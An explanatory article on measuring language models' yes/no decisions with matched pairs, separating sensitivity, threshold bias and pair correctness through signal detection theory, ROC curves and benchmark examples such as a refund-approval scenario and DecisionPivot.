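# Sensitivity, threshold bias and matched-pair correctness in evaluating yes/no decisions by language models

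## What does it mean to test a language model's yes/no decisions with matched pairs?

To test a language model's yes/no decisions with matched pairs, an evaluator writes two versions of each test case. The versions differ in only one fact, which makes the right answer yes in one and no in the other. If the model ignores that fact, it will give the same answer to both versions, and one of those answers will be wrong.

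Developers increasingly build such decisions into software. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) gives the examples of deciding which queue a support ticket belongs in, whether a retrieved passage answers a question, and whether a command is safe to run. In uses like these, the answer goes directly to code, which can act on it without a person reading it first.

### One request, two versions

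A hypothetical shop has 100 refund requests and pays a refund only while the manager's approval is in force. In request 17, a customer returns a kettle with a cracked lid and wants 40 dollars back. Each request has two versions with the same letter, order history and amount, but one ends with the line "Manager's approval: in force" and the other with "Manager's approval: revoked". The evaluator gives the model each version separately and asks whether the shop should pay, which yields 200 answers.

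The two versions of a request form a matched pair. The approval is the status variable, the one fact that differs between them and decides the right answer. The positive member of the pair is the version where yes is right (approval in force), and the negative member is the version where no is right (approval revoked). "Positive" refers only to the right answer, not to whether the answer is welcome.

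A hit is a yes to a positive member: the shop pays what it should pay. A false alarm is a yes to a negative member, and here it means that money leaves the shop without approval. Suppose the model's 200 answers come out like this:

| | Model answers yes | Model answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in force (100 cases) | 90 hits | 10 misses |
| Approval revoked (100 cases) | 60 false alarms | 40 correct rejections |

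The hit rate is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 60%. The model is right in 130 of 200 cases, so its accuracy is 65%. Accuracy alone doesn't show that 60 of the 70 errors are unauthorised payments, which is probably what the shop most wants to know.

### From an answer to a score

A bare yes also doesn't show how close the decision was. Evaluators therefore look for a score, a number that measures how strongly the model favours yes. The score can be the probability of yes, p, or the log-odds of yes against no, ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 0.8 corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, 0.2 to −1.39, and 0.5 to zero. The threshold is the score above which the answer counts as yes, usually a probability of 0.5. The four common ways to get an answer and a score from a model can give different results.

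The simplest way to get a yes/no decision from a model is to let it write a reply and look for "yes" or "no". *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on building a fast decision model, lists the drawbacks: every token needs another pass through the network, a program then has to parse the text, and the text does not directly give the probabilities of the options. The score from one written reply is 1 or 0, whether the model barely preferred yes or was nearly certain of it. Some replies contain no usable answer. Zhang and Qi (2026), in *Decision Models*, gave 1,000 cases to eleven model configurations. One that reasoned in writing before it answered returned eleven invalid responses because it ran out of room or broke off, and Zhang and Qi counted these as errors. In a matched-pair test, an evaluator who instead counts unreadable replies as "no" will make the model look more cautious than it is.

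Token probabilities give a finer reading. Before writing its first token, the model assigns a probability to every possible token. If "Yes" has 0.60 and "No" has 0.15, with the rest spread over other words, the evaluator divides the probability of "Yes" by the sum of the two and gets 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. The log-odds, ln(0.60 / 0.15) = 1.39, need no such correction. This method takes one pass through the network and works with an ordinary language model, provided that the evaluator has access to its probabilities. However, the result may not reflect the answer the model would have written. Tang and Zheng cite earlier work in which the first-token probabilities of instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests) did not match the answers the models then wrote. A model that often opens with "Based on the order history" gives both "Yes" and "No" tiny probabilities at that position,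 and their ratio may mean very little. In one comparison that Tang and Zheng review, though, the first-token and written answers matched exactly whenever the written answer was valid.

An evaluator without access to token probabilities can put the same case to the model many times, with random sampling switched on, and use the share of yes answers as the score, so 14 yeses in 20 runs give 0.70. This also suits models that reason before they answer. Once such a model has written that the approval is void, its final "no" is close to certain, so the probability of that last word doesn't show that another run might have concluded yes. Repeated sampling captures that variation, but it is coarse. With 20 runs, a score of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.10, and the difference between 0.70 for one member of a pair and 0.60 for the other is smaller than its standard error of 0.15. If all 20 answers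 are yes, the log-odds are infinite, and the evaluator has to adjust them or use the shares instead.

The last way is to use a model whose output is the score.

### Decision models

A decision model takes a case, a question and a fixed set of options, and returns a probability for each option instead of text. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives a formal definition. The model computes a number z for every option, divides it by a constant T (the "temperature"), and turns the results into probabilities that sum to one. With only two options this becomes

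p(yes) = exp(z_yes / T) / (exp(z_yes / T) + exp(z_no / T)),

and the log-odds are simply (z_yes − z_no) / T. Changing T stretches or squeezes every score but cannot carry one across the 0.5 mark, so it makes a model look more or less confident without changing any of its decisions at that threshold.

Models compute z in different ways. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) describes one design that inserts a marker into the input for each option and reads a number at each marker. Another design uses the token-probability method from above, restricted to the first token at which the options differ. The two are similar for testing purposes. Tang and Zheng's review of 28 papers from the first days of this research found no evidence so far that the special output format makes a model more accurate than an ordinary language model read through its token probabilities.

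TypeSafe started the trend for decision models when it released one called Jev on 15 September 2026. Jev's appeal was that it was cheap and fast. TypeSafe charged 0.042 dollars per million input tokens and nothing for output, and reported response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, preferred the name "decision models" to TypeSafe's "System One models" and recommended them for anything that amounts to classification, such as spam detection or ranking. Competitors followed within weeks. Technopolis News' *Decision models go mainstream, from Azure to a two-person startup* (2026) counts dozens of them, attributes this to how easy the models are to build, and mentions an Amazon engineer who made one in a weekend. It also reports that decision models received more than a quarter of the AI requests sent in October through the router of Vercel,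 which connects developers' applications to AI providers. Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel* puts the share at nearly a third, but warns that Vercel's customers are not the whole market.

With these models, somebody has to choose the threshold. According to *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), OpenAI advises users to set probability thresholds for routing, filtering and review. Zhang and Qi count a value of 0.5 or higher as yes. One study in Tang and Zheng's review found that Jev's probabilities come in steps of 0.01, so a change in the approval that moves the score by less than a step can leave the reported probability unchanged. Another found that 4 of 510 labels changed between identical runs.

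### Why the cases come in pairs

Counting correct answers on 100 real requests from the shop's files would take half as much writing as matched pairs, but it could favor a model that ignores the approval line. Suppose the approval was in force in 90 of the requests. A model that always says yes would score 90%, while a model that reads the approval line every time but answers 15 requests wrongly would score 85%.

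Balancing the two kinds of case does not fully solve this problem, because the kinds may differ in other ways. Managers might revoke approvals mostly for large sums. If 45 of the 50 requests with a revoked approval are for more than 500 dollars, but only 5 of the 50 with an approval in force are, the rule "refuse anything above 500 dollars" gets 90 of 100 right without using the approval status. Real datasets contain such shortcuts. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, cite a finding about SNLI, a dataset in which a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in examples where it does. In DROP, a dataset of questions about short passages, the most frequent answer to "How many...?" is 2.

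Matched pairs remove the advantage of these shortcuts. The amount is the same in both versions of a request, so the 500-dollar rule gives both the same answer and gets exactly one of them right. The same is true of always saying yes, and of any other fixed rule that uses only what the two versions share. Each of these rules gets 100 of the 200 answers right, however well it did on the shop's files.

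The two versions have to differ in some words, and those words can themselves be a cue. A model might react to the negative tone of "revoked" without connecting it to the rule about refunds, and if every pair uses the same two phrases, the results can't distinguish this from understanding. It helps to vary the wording from pair to pair, or to change a fact whose wording hints less at the answer. Zhang and Qi built 25 minimal pairs around a policy for grading computer incidents: if a core workflow is blocked for all users and no data is lost, the grade is 3 without a workaround and 1 with one. Eight of their eleven configurations graded all 50 cases correctly, which suggests that a short, explicit policy is no longer difficult enough to test current models well.

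### Where the method comes from

Signal detection theory is the older of the method's two roots. It comes from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive, and Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces it to work published in 1954 that grew out of statistical decision theory. His example is a foggy night on which you think you hear footsteps. The theory assumes that you combine the sounds and the vague outline into a single number, the strength of the evidence, and say "someone is there" if that number exceeds a criterion. If you expect a friend, you lower the criterion. You then notice more real visitors and also imagine more of them, though your hearing is no better. Hits and false alarms together allow the experimenter to estimate separately how well a person discriminates and how inclined that person is to say yes. A readiness to say yes can be reasonable.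 For an airport baggage screener, a false alarm leads to a bag search, whereas a miss may lead to the loss of an aeroplane. In a language model, the score corresponds to the evidence and the threshold to the criterion. The analogy is imperfect in one respect, because a person's evidence varies from trial to trial even when the stimulus stays the same, whereas a model's token probabilities for a fixed text hardly vary. Most of the spread in the model's scores comes from differences between requests.

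The pairing comes from research on language processing. Gardner and colleagues gave the method its name and a measure, but credited the basic idea of minimally contrasting examples to earlier work such as that of Levesque and colleagues in 2011. They proposed that dataset creators slightly alter items from their own test set, usually so that the right answer changes. For instance, changing "dogs" to "cats" in "two similarly-colored chow dogs are face to face in one image" makes the statement false. An original item's altered neighbours form its contrast set, and a model is "contrast consistent" only if it answers every item in the set correctly. Gardner and colleagues built such sets for ten datasets, which took about one person-week per thousand items, and found that models did up to 25% worse on them than on the original tests. They cautioned that a contrast set can show that a model fails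 to track the relevant distinction, but no finite set of neighbours can prove that it succeeds. Some of their edits are also looser than a matched pair permits. The refund pairs change only the approval, but to turn a negative film review into a positive one, Gardner and colleagues rewrote several phrases at once. Such edits can reveal errors, but they don't show which phrase changed the model's answer.

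### Three questions to keep apart

The evaluator can use the 200 scored refund answers to measure three things. Sensitivity is how well the model separates requests with a valid approval from requests without one. (In medical testing, as Landy notes, the word means the hit rate alone, and a model that pays everyone would have a perfect hit rate.) Threshold bias is the model's tendency to pay or to refuse whatever the approval line contains. Pair correctness, which the shop might care about most, is the share of the 100 requests for which the model both pays when the approval is in force and refuses when it is revoked. The table of hits and false alarms is not enough to calculate pair correctness, because it does not record which requests the model got wrong.

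## Why can a score move in the right direction while the decision stays wrong?

A model gets both versions of a refund request right only if the threshold lies between its two scores. Write p⁺ for the probability of yes when the approval is in force, p⁻ for the probability of yes when the approval is revoked, and t for the threshold. The condition is then

p⁺ > t > p⁻.

A score that moves in the right direction meets only the weaker condition p⁺ > p⁻. Both scores can still lie on the same side of the threshold, in which case the model gives the same answer to both questions in the pair.

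Imagine two models that treat all 100 requests alike. Model A scores every request 0.90 with a valid approval and 0.70 with a revoked one. Model B scores them 0.51 and 0.49. The within-pair shift, which is the positive member's score minus the negative member's, is 0.20 for A and 0.02 for B, so A reacts ten times as strongly to the approval line. At a threshold of 0.5, though, A pays in all 200 cases and gets no pair right, while B gets all 100 pairs right. (B would still be a worrying model to deploy, since a slight change of wording could carry its scores across 0.5.)

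It helps to rewrite the condition with the midpoint of the two scores, m = (p⁺ + p⁻)/2, and the shift, s = p⁺ − p⁻. Both answers are right when

|m − t| < s/2,

so the midpoint has to be closer to the threshold than half the shift. Model A's midpoint of 0.80 is 0.30 away from the threshold, and half its shift is only 0.10. Model B's midpoint is exactly on the threshold, so any positive shift is enough.

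Pair correctness cannot exceed pair direction, the share of pairs with a positive shift, because no threshold can give correct answers to both questions in a pair when their scores are in the wrong order. But pair correctness can be zero even when pair direction is 100%, as it is for Model A.

### The mean shift covers every threshold

Evaluators often report the average within-pair shift over all pairs. This average has an exact meaning in terms of hits and false alarms. Take one case with a score of 0.70 and try every threshold from 0 to 1. The model answers yes at every threshold below 0.70 and no at every threshold above it, so it answers yes at 70% of the thresholds. Any score p is in this way the share of thresholds at which the answer is yes. The average score of the positive members is then the hit rate averaged over all thresholds, and the average score of the negative members is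 the false-alarm rate averaged over all thresholds. Subtracting one from the other gives

mean(p⁺) − mean(p⁻) = ∫₀¹ [H(t) − F(t)] dt,

where H(t) and F(t) are the hit rate and the false-alarm rate at threshold t.

For model A, H(t) − F(t) is 1 between 0.70 and 0.90 and 0 elsewhere, so the area is 0.20. For model B, it is 1 between 0.49 and 0.51 and 0 elsewhere, so the area is 0.02. The mean shift is the average difference the shop would get if it drew a new threshold at random for every batch of requests. But the shop always uses 0.5, where the difference is 0 for A and 1 for B.

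Medical statisticians use the same identity to compare models that predict disease. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* describes an index by Pencina and colleagues that integrates the hit rate and the false-alarm rate over all cutoffs from 0 to 1. According to *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants*, Pencina and colleagues showed that this index equals the change in the "discrimination slope", which is the difference in mean predicted risk between people with and without the disease.

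Very different sets of decisions can produce the same mean shift:

| Scores of the 100 pairs (in force / revoked) | Mean shift | Pairs right at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs 0.90 / 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 20 pairs 1.00 / 0.00, 80 pairs 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.20 | 20 |
| All pairs 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.20 | 100 |

Only a mean shift above 0.5 guarantees some correct pairs. Two scores on the same side of 0.5 can differ by at most 0.5, and no two scores can differ by more than 1. With a mean shift of s̄, the share of correct pairs must therefore be at least 2s̄ − 1. For example, a mean shift of 0.60 guarantees that at least 20% of the pairs are correct.

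The mean shift also depends on a decision model's temperature. At temperature 1, Model B's log-odds are 0.04 and −0.04. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 changes them to 0.40 and −0.40, or probabilities of about 0.60 and 0.40. The mean shift rises from 0.02 to about 0.20, but every decision stays the same.

### Direction and correctness in DecisionPivot

Zhuang, Lei and colleagues (2026) measured pair direction and pair correctness on the same pairs in *DecisionPivot*, a benchmark from StartLux Labs, a developer of decision models. Its core has 7,800 generated items in 13 families, such as whether a user may open a folder, whether a room booking clashes with another, and whether a set of software packages will install. For each item, a program draws a structured case, computes the right answer and writes the case out as text with invented names. It also produces related cases with different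 right answers, in most families by changing one decisive detail and keeping the surrounding details. Eight of the families consist of yes/no questions, with 300 matched pairs each, or 2,400 in all.

An error in the program that computes the answers would make them wrong, so for each family, a team member who had not read the program wrote a separate solver. The solvers agreed with all 600 answers. At least two people also read every item. Rules based on text length, number of lines or vocabulary scored close to chance, but shortcuts that use part of the case can still work. In the family about tool calls, checking only whether the call fits its technical schema gets 91.7% of the items right. Zhuang and colleagues later generated 4,200 new items for seven of the families, and the ranking of 34 models hardly changed. Because the new items came from the same programs, this doesn't show that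 the ranking would hold for cases somebody else designed.

One pair concerns a catalogue listing with 32 fields. One of the buyer's conditions is that the price plus the shipping fee must be less than 500.84 Swedish kronor. The price is 476.80. With a shipping fee of 24.03, the total is 500.83 and the right answer is yes. With a fee of 24.05, the total is 500.85 and the right answer is no. Perplexity Decider, a decision model from the AI search company Perplexity, gave yes a probability of 0.86 in the first case and 0.84 in the second. The score moved in the right direction, but the model still accepted both versions of the listing. StartLux's one-pass model, Instant, made the same error with 0.90 and 0.83. Clef 27B, from Cloudflare, gave 0.09 both times. GLM-5.3, a general chat model that reasons before it answers, gave 1.00 and 0.00.

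This is an unusually hard pair for a model that answers in one pass, since it must add two amounts and compare the result with a limit to the hundredth of a krona. On pairs of this kind, the four one-pass models that Zhuang and colleagues compared got at most 5% right. A shift of 0.02 on a single pair may also be an accident. Over 2,400 pairs, accidents of this sort should roughly balance out, and the gap between direction and correctness remains:

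| Model | Pair direction (%) | Pair correctness (%) | Right direction, but not both answers right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StartLux AutoThink | 97.5 | 87.2 | 10.2 |
| StartLux Instant | 96.2 | 81.2 | 15.0 |
| Perplexity Decider | 92.3 | 74.1 | 18.2 |
| Kev 27B | 84.0 | 45.6 | 38.4 |
| JEV-27B | 82.9 | 48.0 | 34.8 |
| Clef 27B | 78.6 | 25.0 | 53.6 |

Clef 27B gave the positive member the higher score in 78.6% of pairs, but it answered both members correctly in only a quarter of all pairs. Tossing a coin for each answer would also get a quarter of the pairs right, but chance would not order so many pairs correctly, so the model did respond to the decisive details. In most of the pairs that it ordered correctly but still got wrong, it answered no to both members. Choosing the best single threshold after the fact raises pair correctness only to 30.6%, so a badly placed common threshold does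 not explain most of the gap between ordering and correctness.

The two measures can also rank models differently. Kev 27B, an open model by Jared Palmer, scores slightly higher than JEV-27B, from AutoTrust AI Lab, on direction and slightly lower on correctness, so a developer's choice between them would depend on which measure they used. These differences are small enough to be chance.

StartLux AutoThink has the smallest gap. It writes out its reasoning whenever its first probability is below 0.9. StartLux Labs built both the benchmark and the two models at the top of the table, and Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that independent evaluation would be valuable. This conflict of interest casts more doubt on the ranking than on the gap, because StartLux's own models also show the gap.

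Established tests can fail to show such differences. The second part of DecisionPivot is made from 35 public test sets, and Perplexity Decider scored 57.0 on it while JEV-27B scored 54.4. On the generated groups from all 13 families, where a model must get every member of a group right, they scored 70.1% and 44.2%. The two parts also differ in content and scoring, so the grouping alone may not explain the wider gap.

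### Large movements that leave the answer alone

Probabilities often move a long way without crossing a threshold. In *MM-SystemOneBias*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight decision models and five general-purpose models tasks with images, such as judging whether a product has a defect. They then reordered or relabelled the options, appended records from unrelated cases, or added somebody else's verdict or a description of the image, which could be true or false. None of these changes altered the correct answer.

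Li and colleagues found that probabilities often moved even when the decision did not change. Among the decision models' unchanged decisions, the share in which the probability of the chosen answer moved by 10 points or more ranged from 6.61% with new option labels to 32.09% with descriptions that contradicted the image. The range for the general-purpose models was 20.81% to 50.75%. When the added verdict was wrong, the decision models' probability for that wrong answer rose by 7.49 points on average in the unchanged decisions.

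In that experiment, keeping the same answer was often correct, but in a refund pair, a score shift of the same size that doesn't change the answer leaves one of the two answers wrong. The results also suggest a control for matched-pair tests. An unrelated record or a new label can move a score by several points, so an evaluator who finds a small shift after changing the approval should check how far an irrelevant change moves the scores for the same requests.

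*StartLux-Decision* (2026), the report on StartLux's models, contains a control of this kind. Its main test removed the evidence for an answer from the input and recorded whether that answer's probability fell. It fell in 90% to 97% of cases, with mean drops from 0.29 to 0.61 depending on model size. Adding an irrelevant sentence or removing a distracting paragraph changed the mean by no more than 0.015. This is good evidence that the models use the relevant text. But the test counts any fall in probability as a success, whether or not the model changes its answer. If the questions had only two options, a mean drop of 0.29 could occur without any answer changing, while a mean drop of 0.61 would require a change in at least 22% of cases. Removing the evidence for an answer also doesn't always make another answer right, so there may be no correct second answer to score the model against.

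### Why linguists cancel the threshold on purpose

Some researchers have good reasons for crediting the shift and ignoring the threshold. To test whether a language model has learned grammar, linguists often compare the probabilities it assigns to two nearly identical sentences. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal justification for this method. In this account, a sentence's probability depends on how likely anyone is to express its message and on whether the sentence expresses that message grammatically. Two sentences with the same message share the first factor, so comparing them cancels it out.

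To see why a threshold would fail here, suppose a common sentence has a probability of 10⁻⁸, a rare one has 10⁻¹², and a particular grammatical error makes a sentence a thousand times less likely. The faulty version of the common sentence then has a probability of 10⁻¹¹, ten times that of the correct version of the rare sentence, so no threshold puts both correct sentences above both faulty ones. But the correct sentence in each pair is a thousand times more probable than the faulty one, so comparing the two gets both pairs right. Hu and colleagues found an actual case in GPT-2, an early language model, which gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge". Their theory predicts that the probabilities of unpaired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences will overlap, and their tests on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese supported it.

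Critics such as Leivada and colleagues think that a model with real knowledge of grammar should not need the comparison between matched sentences. People can judge a sentence on its own, they argue, so a probability threshold should separate good sentences from bad ones. Hu and colleagues' reply is convincing for grammar. A language model has to give common messages higher probabilities than rare ones, and this alone makes the probabilities of good and bad sentences likely to overlap. That overlap would still be a fault in a model that had to judge each sentence separately.

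Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, applied the same idea to yes/no prompts. He studied emphasis. In reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" fits and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" does not. Seventeen models saw one sentence at a time and had to indicate whether it was acceptable in its context. Pasternak counted a pair as correct if

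log P(Yes | good) + log P(No | bad) > log P(Yes | bad) + log P(No | good).

Moving the terms for each sentence to the same side gives

log [P(Yes | good) / P(No | good)] > log [P(Yes | bad) / P(No | bad)].

The rule therefore counts a pair as correct when the log-odds of yes are higher for the good sentence, which is the same test as pair direction. Any constant preference for "yes" affects both log-odds equally and cancels out. Adding 5 to the log-odds of yes in every case would make the model accept almost everything, but its result under this rule would not change. The shipping-fee scores of 0.86 and 0.84 would count as correct, because their log-odds are 1.82 and 1.66.

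This rule is sensible for Pasternak's question. Both sentences about Phil are good English, and the context only makes one better than the other. The rule validly measures this relative acceptability. It also helps to interpret his results. The yes/no prompts did poorly, and were close to chance when he replaced ordinary emphasis with random symbols. A constant lean toward "yes" cannot explain this failure, because the rule had already removed any such lean, but a badly chosen prompt might.

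When the shop receives a request with a revoked approval, it must decide whether to pay from one score, because it has no second version with a valid approval to compare it with. A rule that adds up the evidence from both versions uses information that the shop will never have.

Showing both sentences at once does not remove the problem if the scoring still combines two runs. Pasternak also asked the models to choose between sentence A and sentence B, in both orders, and summed the log probabilities in the same way, to cancel a preference for either letter. The largest Gemma 4 model had the best result, 95.3%, which means it almost always favoured the better sentence on balance. But a model can pass this test on a pair even if it answers "A" both times, as long as it is more confident when A is the better sentence.

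### What a significant shift adds

A shift in score can be statistically significant without changing any decisions. The usual method tests whether the average shift could plausibly be zero, and with enough pairs even a tiny shift will be significant. Suppose the shifts average 0.02 and have a standard deviation of 0.10. With 100 pairs, the standard error is 0.01 and the result is barely significant. With 2,500 pairs, the standard error is 0.002 and the average shift is ten standard errors from zero, but the model may still give the same answer to both items in every pair.

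Counting how many shifts go in the right direction, instead of averaging them, has a similar weakness. *WFUMB-Recommended Versus Manufacturer-Optimized Protocols for Ultrasound-Guided Attenuation Parameter in Hepatic Steatosis Assessment*, a study of liver scans, warns that a medical index inflates small but consistent differences because it counts every movement in the predicted direction, however small. In another study, *Signed Total Hip–Femoral Neck T-Score Discordance and Prevalent Proximal Femur Fracture*, a difference between two bone measurements had a consistently significant association with fractures, but on its own it hardly separated patients with a fracture from those without, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.547, where 0.5 is chance.

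Pasternak found that all seventeen models gave the better sentence a higher probability more often than chance (p < .001 for each). This result is also about order. Clef 27B would easily pass such a test. If the 2,400 pairs in DecisionPivot are independent, its pair direction of 78.6% is about 28 standard errors above the 50% expected from random scores. Yet it made at least one error in three out of four pairs.

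## How is sensitivity separated from a general lean toward one answer?

Signal detection theory converts the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into positions on a common scale. The distance between the two positions measures sensitivity, and their average measures the lean toward yes or no. The shop's refund model has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 60%, which are enough to calculate both measures if a few assumptions about the model's evidence hold.

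### The equal-variance model

Let x be the strength of the model's evidence for paying a given request. On average, x is higher for requests with a valid approval than for those with a revoked one. It also varies within each group, because other details, such as a clear letter or a small amount, may count in the customer's favour. In the standard version of the theory, x follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) for each group. The two distributions have the same standard deviation, which serves as the unit for x.

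The distance between the centres of the two curves is the sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). If zero lies halfway between the centres, they are at +d′/2 and −d′/2. The model pays whenever x exceeds a threshold, and c, the criterion, is the position of that threshold. The hit rate H is the share of the upper curve above c, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of the lower curve above c. With Φ(u) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below u,

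H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d′/2 − c).

The function z reverses Φ and turns a share back into a number of standard deviations. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Applying z to both equations gives

z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c.

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes c, and adding them removes d′. This leaves the two standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

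c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

For the refund model, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.60) is 0.25, so d′ is about 1.03 and c is about −0.77. This d′ is modest, since two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart overlap heavily. A negative c means the model leans toward paying, while a positive c would mean it leans toward refusing. The threshold of −0.77 is below the centre of the revoked requests, at −0.51, so the model pays more than half of them. At c = 0, misses and false alarms would occur at the same rate.

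### One sensitivity, many thresholds

If the shop moved the threshold and the model's evidence stayed the same, d′ would remain at 1.03 while both rates changed together:

| c | Hit rate H | False-alarm rate F | Accuracy | H − F | H + F − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.80 | 99% | 90% | 54% | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| −0.77 | 90% | 60% | 65% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 70% | 30% | 70% | 0.39 | 0 |
| +0.77 | 40% | 10% | 65% | 0.30 | −0.50 |

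The last two columns contain simpler measures that don't rely on bell curves. H − F is the gap between the two rates. When there are as many positive as negative cases, it equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so it gives the same information as accuracy but puts chance performance at 0. H + F − 1 measures the lean. It is 1 for a model that always says yes, −1 for one that always says no, and 0 for one that says yes half the time. Both measures are easy to explain and always finite. But H − F falls to 0.09 in the first row, although the evidence there is as good as in every other row. An evaluator who used it to measure sensitivity could mistake an extreme threshold for an inability to tell the cases apart.

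Accuracy has the same weakness, and it also hides the direction of the lean, since the second and fourth rows both have an accuracy of 65%. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a real example from When2Call, a benchmark in which a model must decide whether a request calls for a software tool. The paper compares Google's gemma-2-9b with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. When accuracy was measured separately on requests that needed the tool and requests that didn't, the average of the two was 0.65 for gemma-2-9b and 0.64 for Phi-3.5-mini. But c was +0.76 for gemma-2-9b and −0.64 for Phi-3.5-mini. Under the equal-variance model, these figures imply that gemma-2-9b called the tool in roughly 40% of the cases that needed it and 10% of those that didn't, whereas Phi-3.5-mini called it in roughly 86% and 58%. To improve the results, a developer would have to make gemma-2-9b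 more willing to call the tool and Phi-3.5-mini less willing, but couldn't tell this from the accuracy figures.

People and models can have similar sensitivity but lean differently toward one answer. In *FriendBench*, Girard, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed human raters and video models 20-second clips of two people talking and asked whether the two already knew each other or were strangers. Half of the 96 pairs knew each other. With "familiar" counted as the yes answer, d′ was 1.16 for the majority vote of the human raters and 1.12 for the best video model, from Google's Gemini family. Their c values were 0.06 and 0.77, which means the model leaned more toward "stranger". The human majority recognised 70% of the familiar pairs and 75% of the strangers, while the model recognised 42% of the familiar pairs and 92% of the strangers.

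Girard and colleagues describe this as a difference in "effective prior", meaning that the model answers as if strangers were more common than they were. The equal-variance model makes it possible to estimate how much more common. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the most accurate threshold is

c = (1/d′) × ln(share of no cases / share of yes cases).

With a d′ of 1.12, a c of 0.77 would be ideal if about 70% of the pairs were strangers. Only half the pairs in the test were, so a threshold at c = 0 would have raised the model's accuracy from 67% to about 71%, close to the human majority's 72%. The 70% figure describes the model's answers but doesn't explain them. Girard and colleagues doubt that the models have learned how common strangers really are, because the lean varies widely in size, and even in direction, between models. With 96 clips, the estimates for any single model are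 also imprecise.

### ROC curves and the area under them

When a model gives only yes or no, the evaluator has a single pair of rates and needs the bell curves to infer what would happen at other thresholds. With scores, the evaluator can instead try every threshold on the 200 refund scores and plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for each. The resulting ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve runs from the corner where the model never pays to the corner where it always pays. If a model's scores are unrelated to the approval, its curve follows the diagonal between those corners. A better model's curve bulges toward the corner with all the hits and no false alarms.

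The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative case, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. If the equal-variance model holds, AUC = Φ(d′/√2), which gives about 0.77 for the refund model.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Lowering a decision model's temperature can multiply the mean within-pair shift by ten, but it doesn't change the AUC. Adding the same amount to the log-odds of every case doesn't change it either. AUC therefore measures sensitivity without threshold bias. For the same reason, it doesn't measure whether the decisions are right. Model A scored every valid request 0.90 and every revoked one 0.70, so its AUC is 1, but it pays in all 200 cases, including the revoked ones.

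Like AUC, pair direction depends only on the order of the scores, but it compares each positive case only with the negative version of the same request. With 100 pairs, that is 100 comparisons, whereas AUC compares every positive case with every negative case, for 10,000 in total. Suppose the kettle request scores 0.95 with a valid approval and 0.85 with a revoked one, while a less convincing request for a sofa scores 0.40 and 0.20. Both pairs are in the right order, so pair direction is 100%. But the kettle request with a revoked approval scores higher than the sofa request with a valid one, so only three of AUC's four comparisons are right and AUC is 0.75.

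The cause is the case offset, the part of the score that both versions of a request share and that differs from one request to the next. It cancels out within a pair and remains in comparisons between pairs. If the offsets, the remaining variation and the effect of the approval are independent and the variation is normal, then

pair direction = Φ(s / √(2σ²)) and AUC ≈ Φ(s / √(2(ω² + σ²))),

where s is the average shift in log-odds, ω is the standard deviation of the offsets, and σ is the standard deviation of whatever else varies from one case to the next. With s = 1, ω = 2 and σ = 0.5, pair direction is 92% and AUC is only 0.63. The approval line almost always moves the score in the right direction, but differences between requests are so large that the score alone is a poor guide to whether a given request has a valid approval.

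Pair direction is the measure to use for checking whether the model responds to the approval. AUC is more relevant for a shop that must apply one threshold to all its requests.

### What counts as noise when the model always gives the same answer

A model's token probabilities for a fixed text hardly vary, so the bell curves describe variation between cases. A d′ of 1.03 means the average difference between valid and revoked requests is about as large as the typical spread among requests of one kind.

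This makes d′ a property of the model and the test set together. In the example with s = 1, ω = 2 and σ = 0.5, d′ measured on the log-odds is 1/√4.25, or 0.49. If the evaluator had picked more uniform requests, such as only kettles for about 40 dollars, and ω had been 0.5, d′ would have been 1.41. The model's response to the approval line would be the same in both tests. Comparing two models by d′ therefore requires testing both on the same cases, and d′ values from different benchmarks can't be compared directly.

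An estimate of d′ is uncertain because a different set of requests could have given a different value. Running a deterministic model again on the same requests produces the same answers, which can be mistaken for a lack of uncertainty. Evaluators usually estimate the uncertainty with the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the original requests, with replacement, and recalculates d′ for each. The bootstrap should draw both members of a pair, and all rewordings of the same request, together, because they are not independent.

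### When the curves have different widths

Evidence may vary more among requests of one kind than of the other. For example, valid approvals might all move the score to about the same level, while revoked ones sometimes change it a lot and sometimes hardly at all. The formula for d′ then gives different results at different thresholds, even though the model's ability to separate the cases hasn't changed.

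The ROC curve shows whether this is happening. When the evaluator plots z(H) against z(F) instead of H against F, the equal-variance model predicts a straight line with a slope of 1. With unequal widths the line is still straight, but its slope is the standard deviation of the negative cases divided by that of the positive cases:

z(H) = k + b·z(F), so that d′ = k + (b − 1)·z(F).

Unless b is 1, d′ changes with the false-alarm rate.

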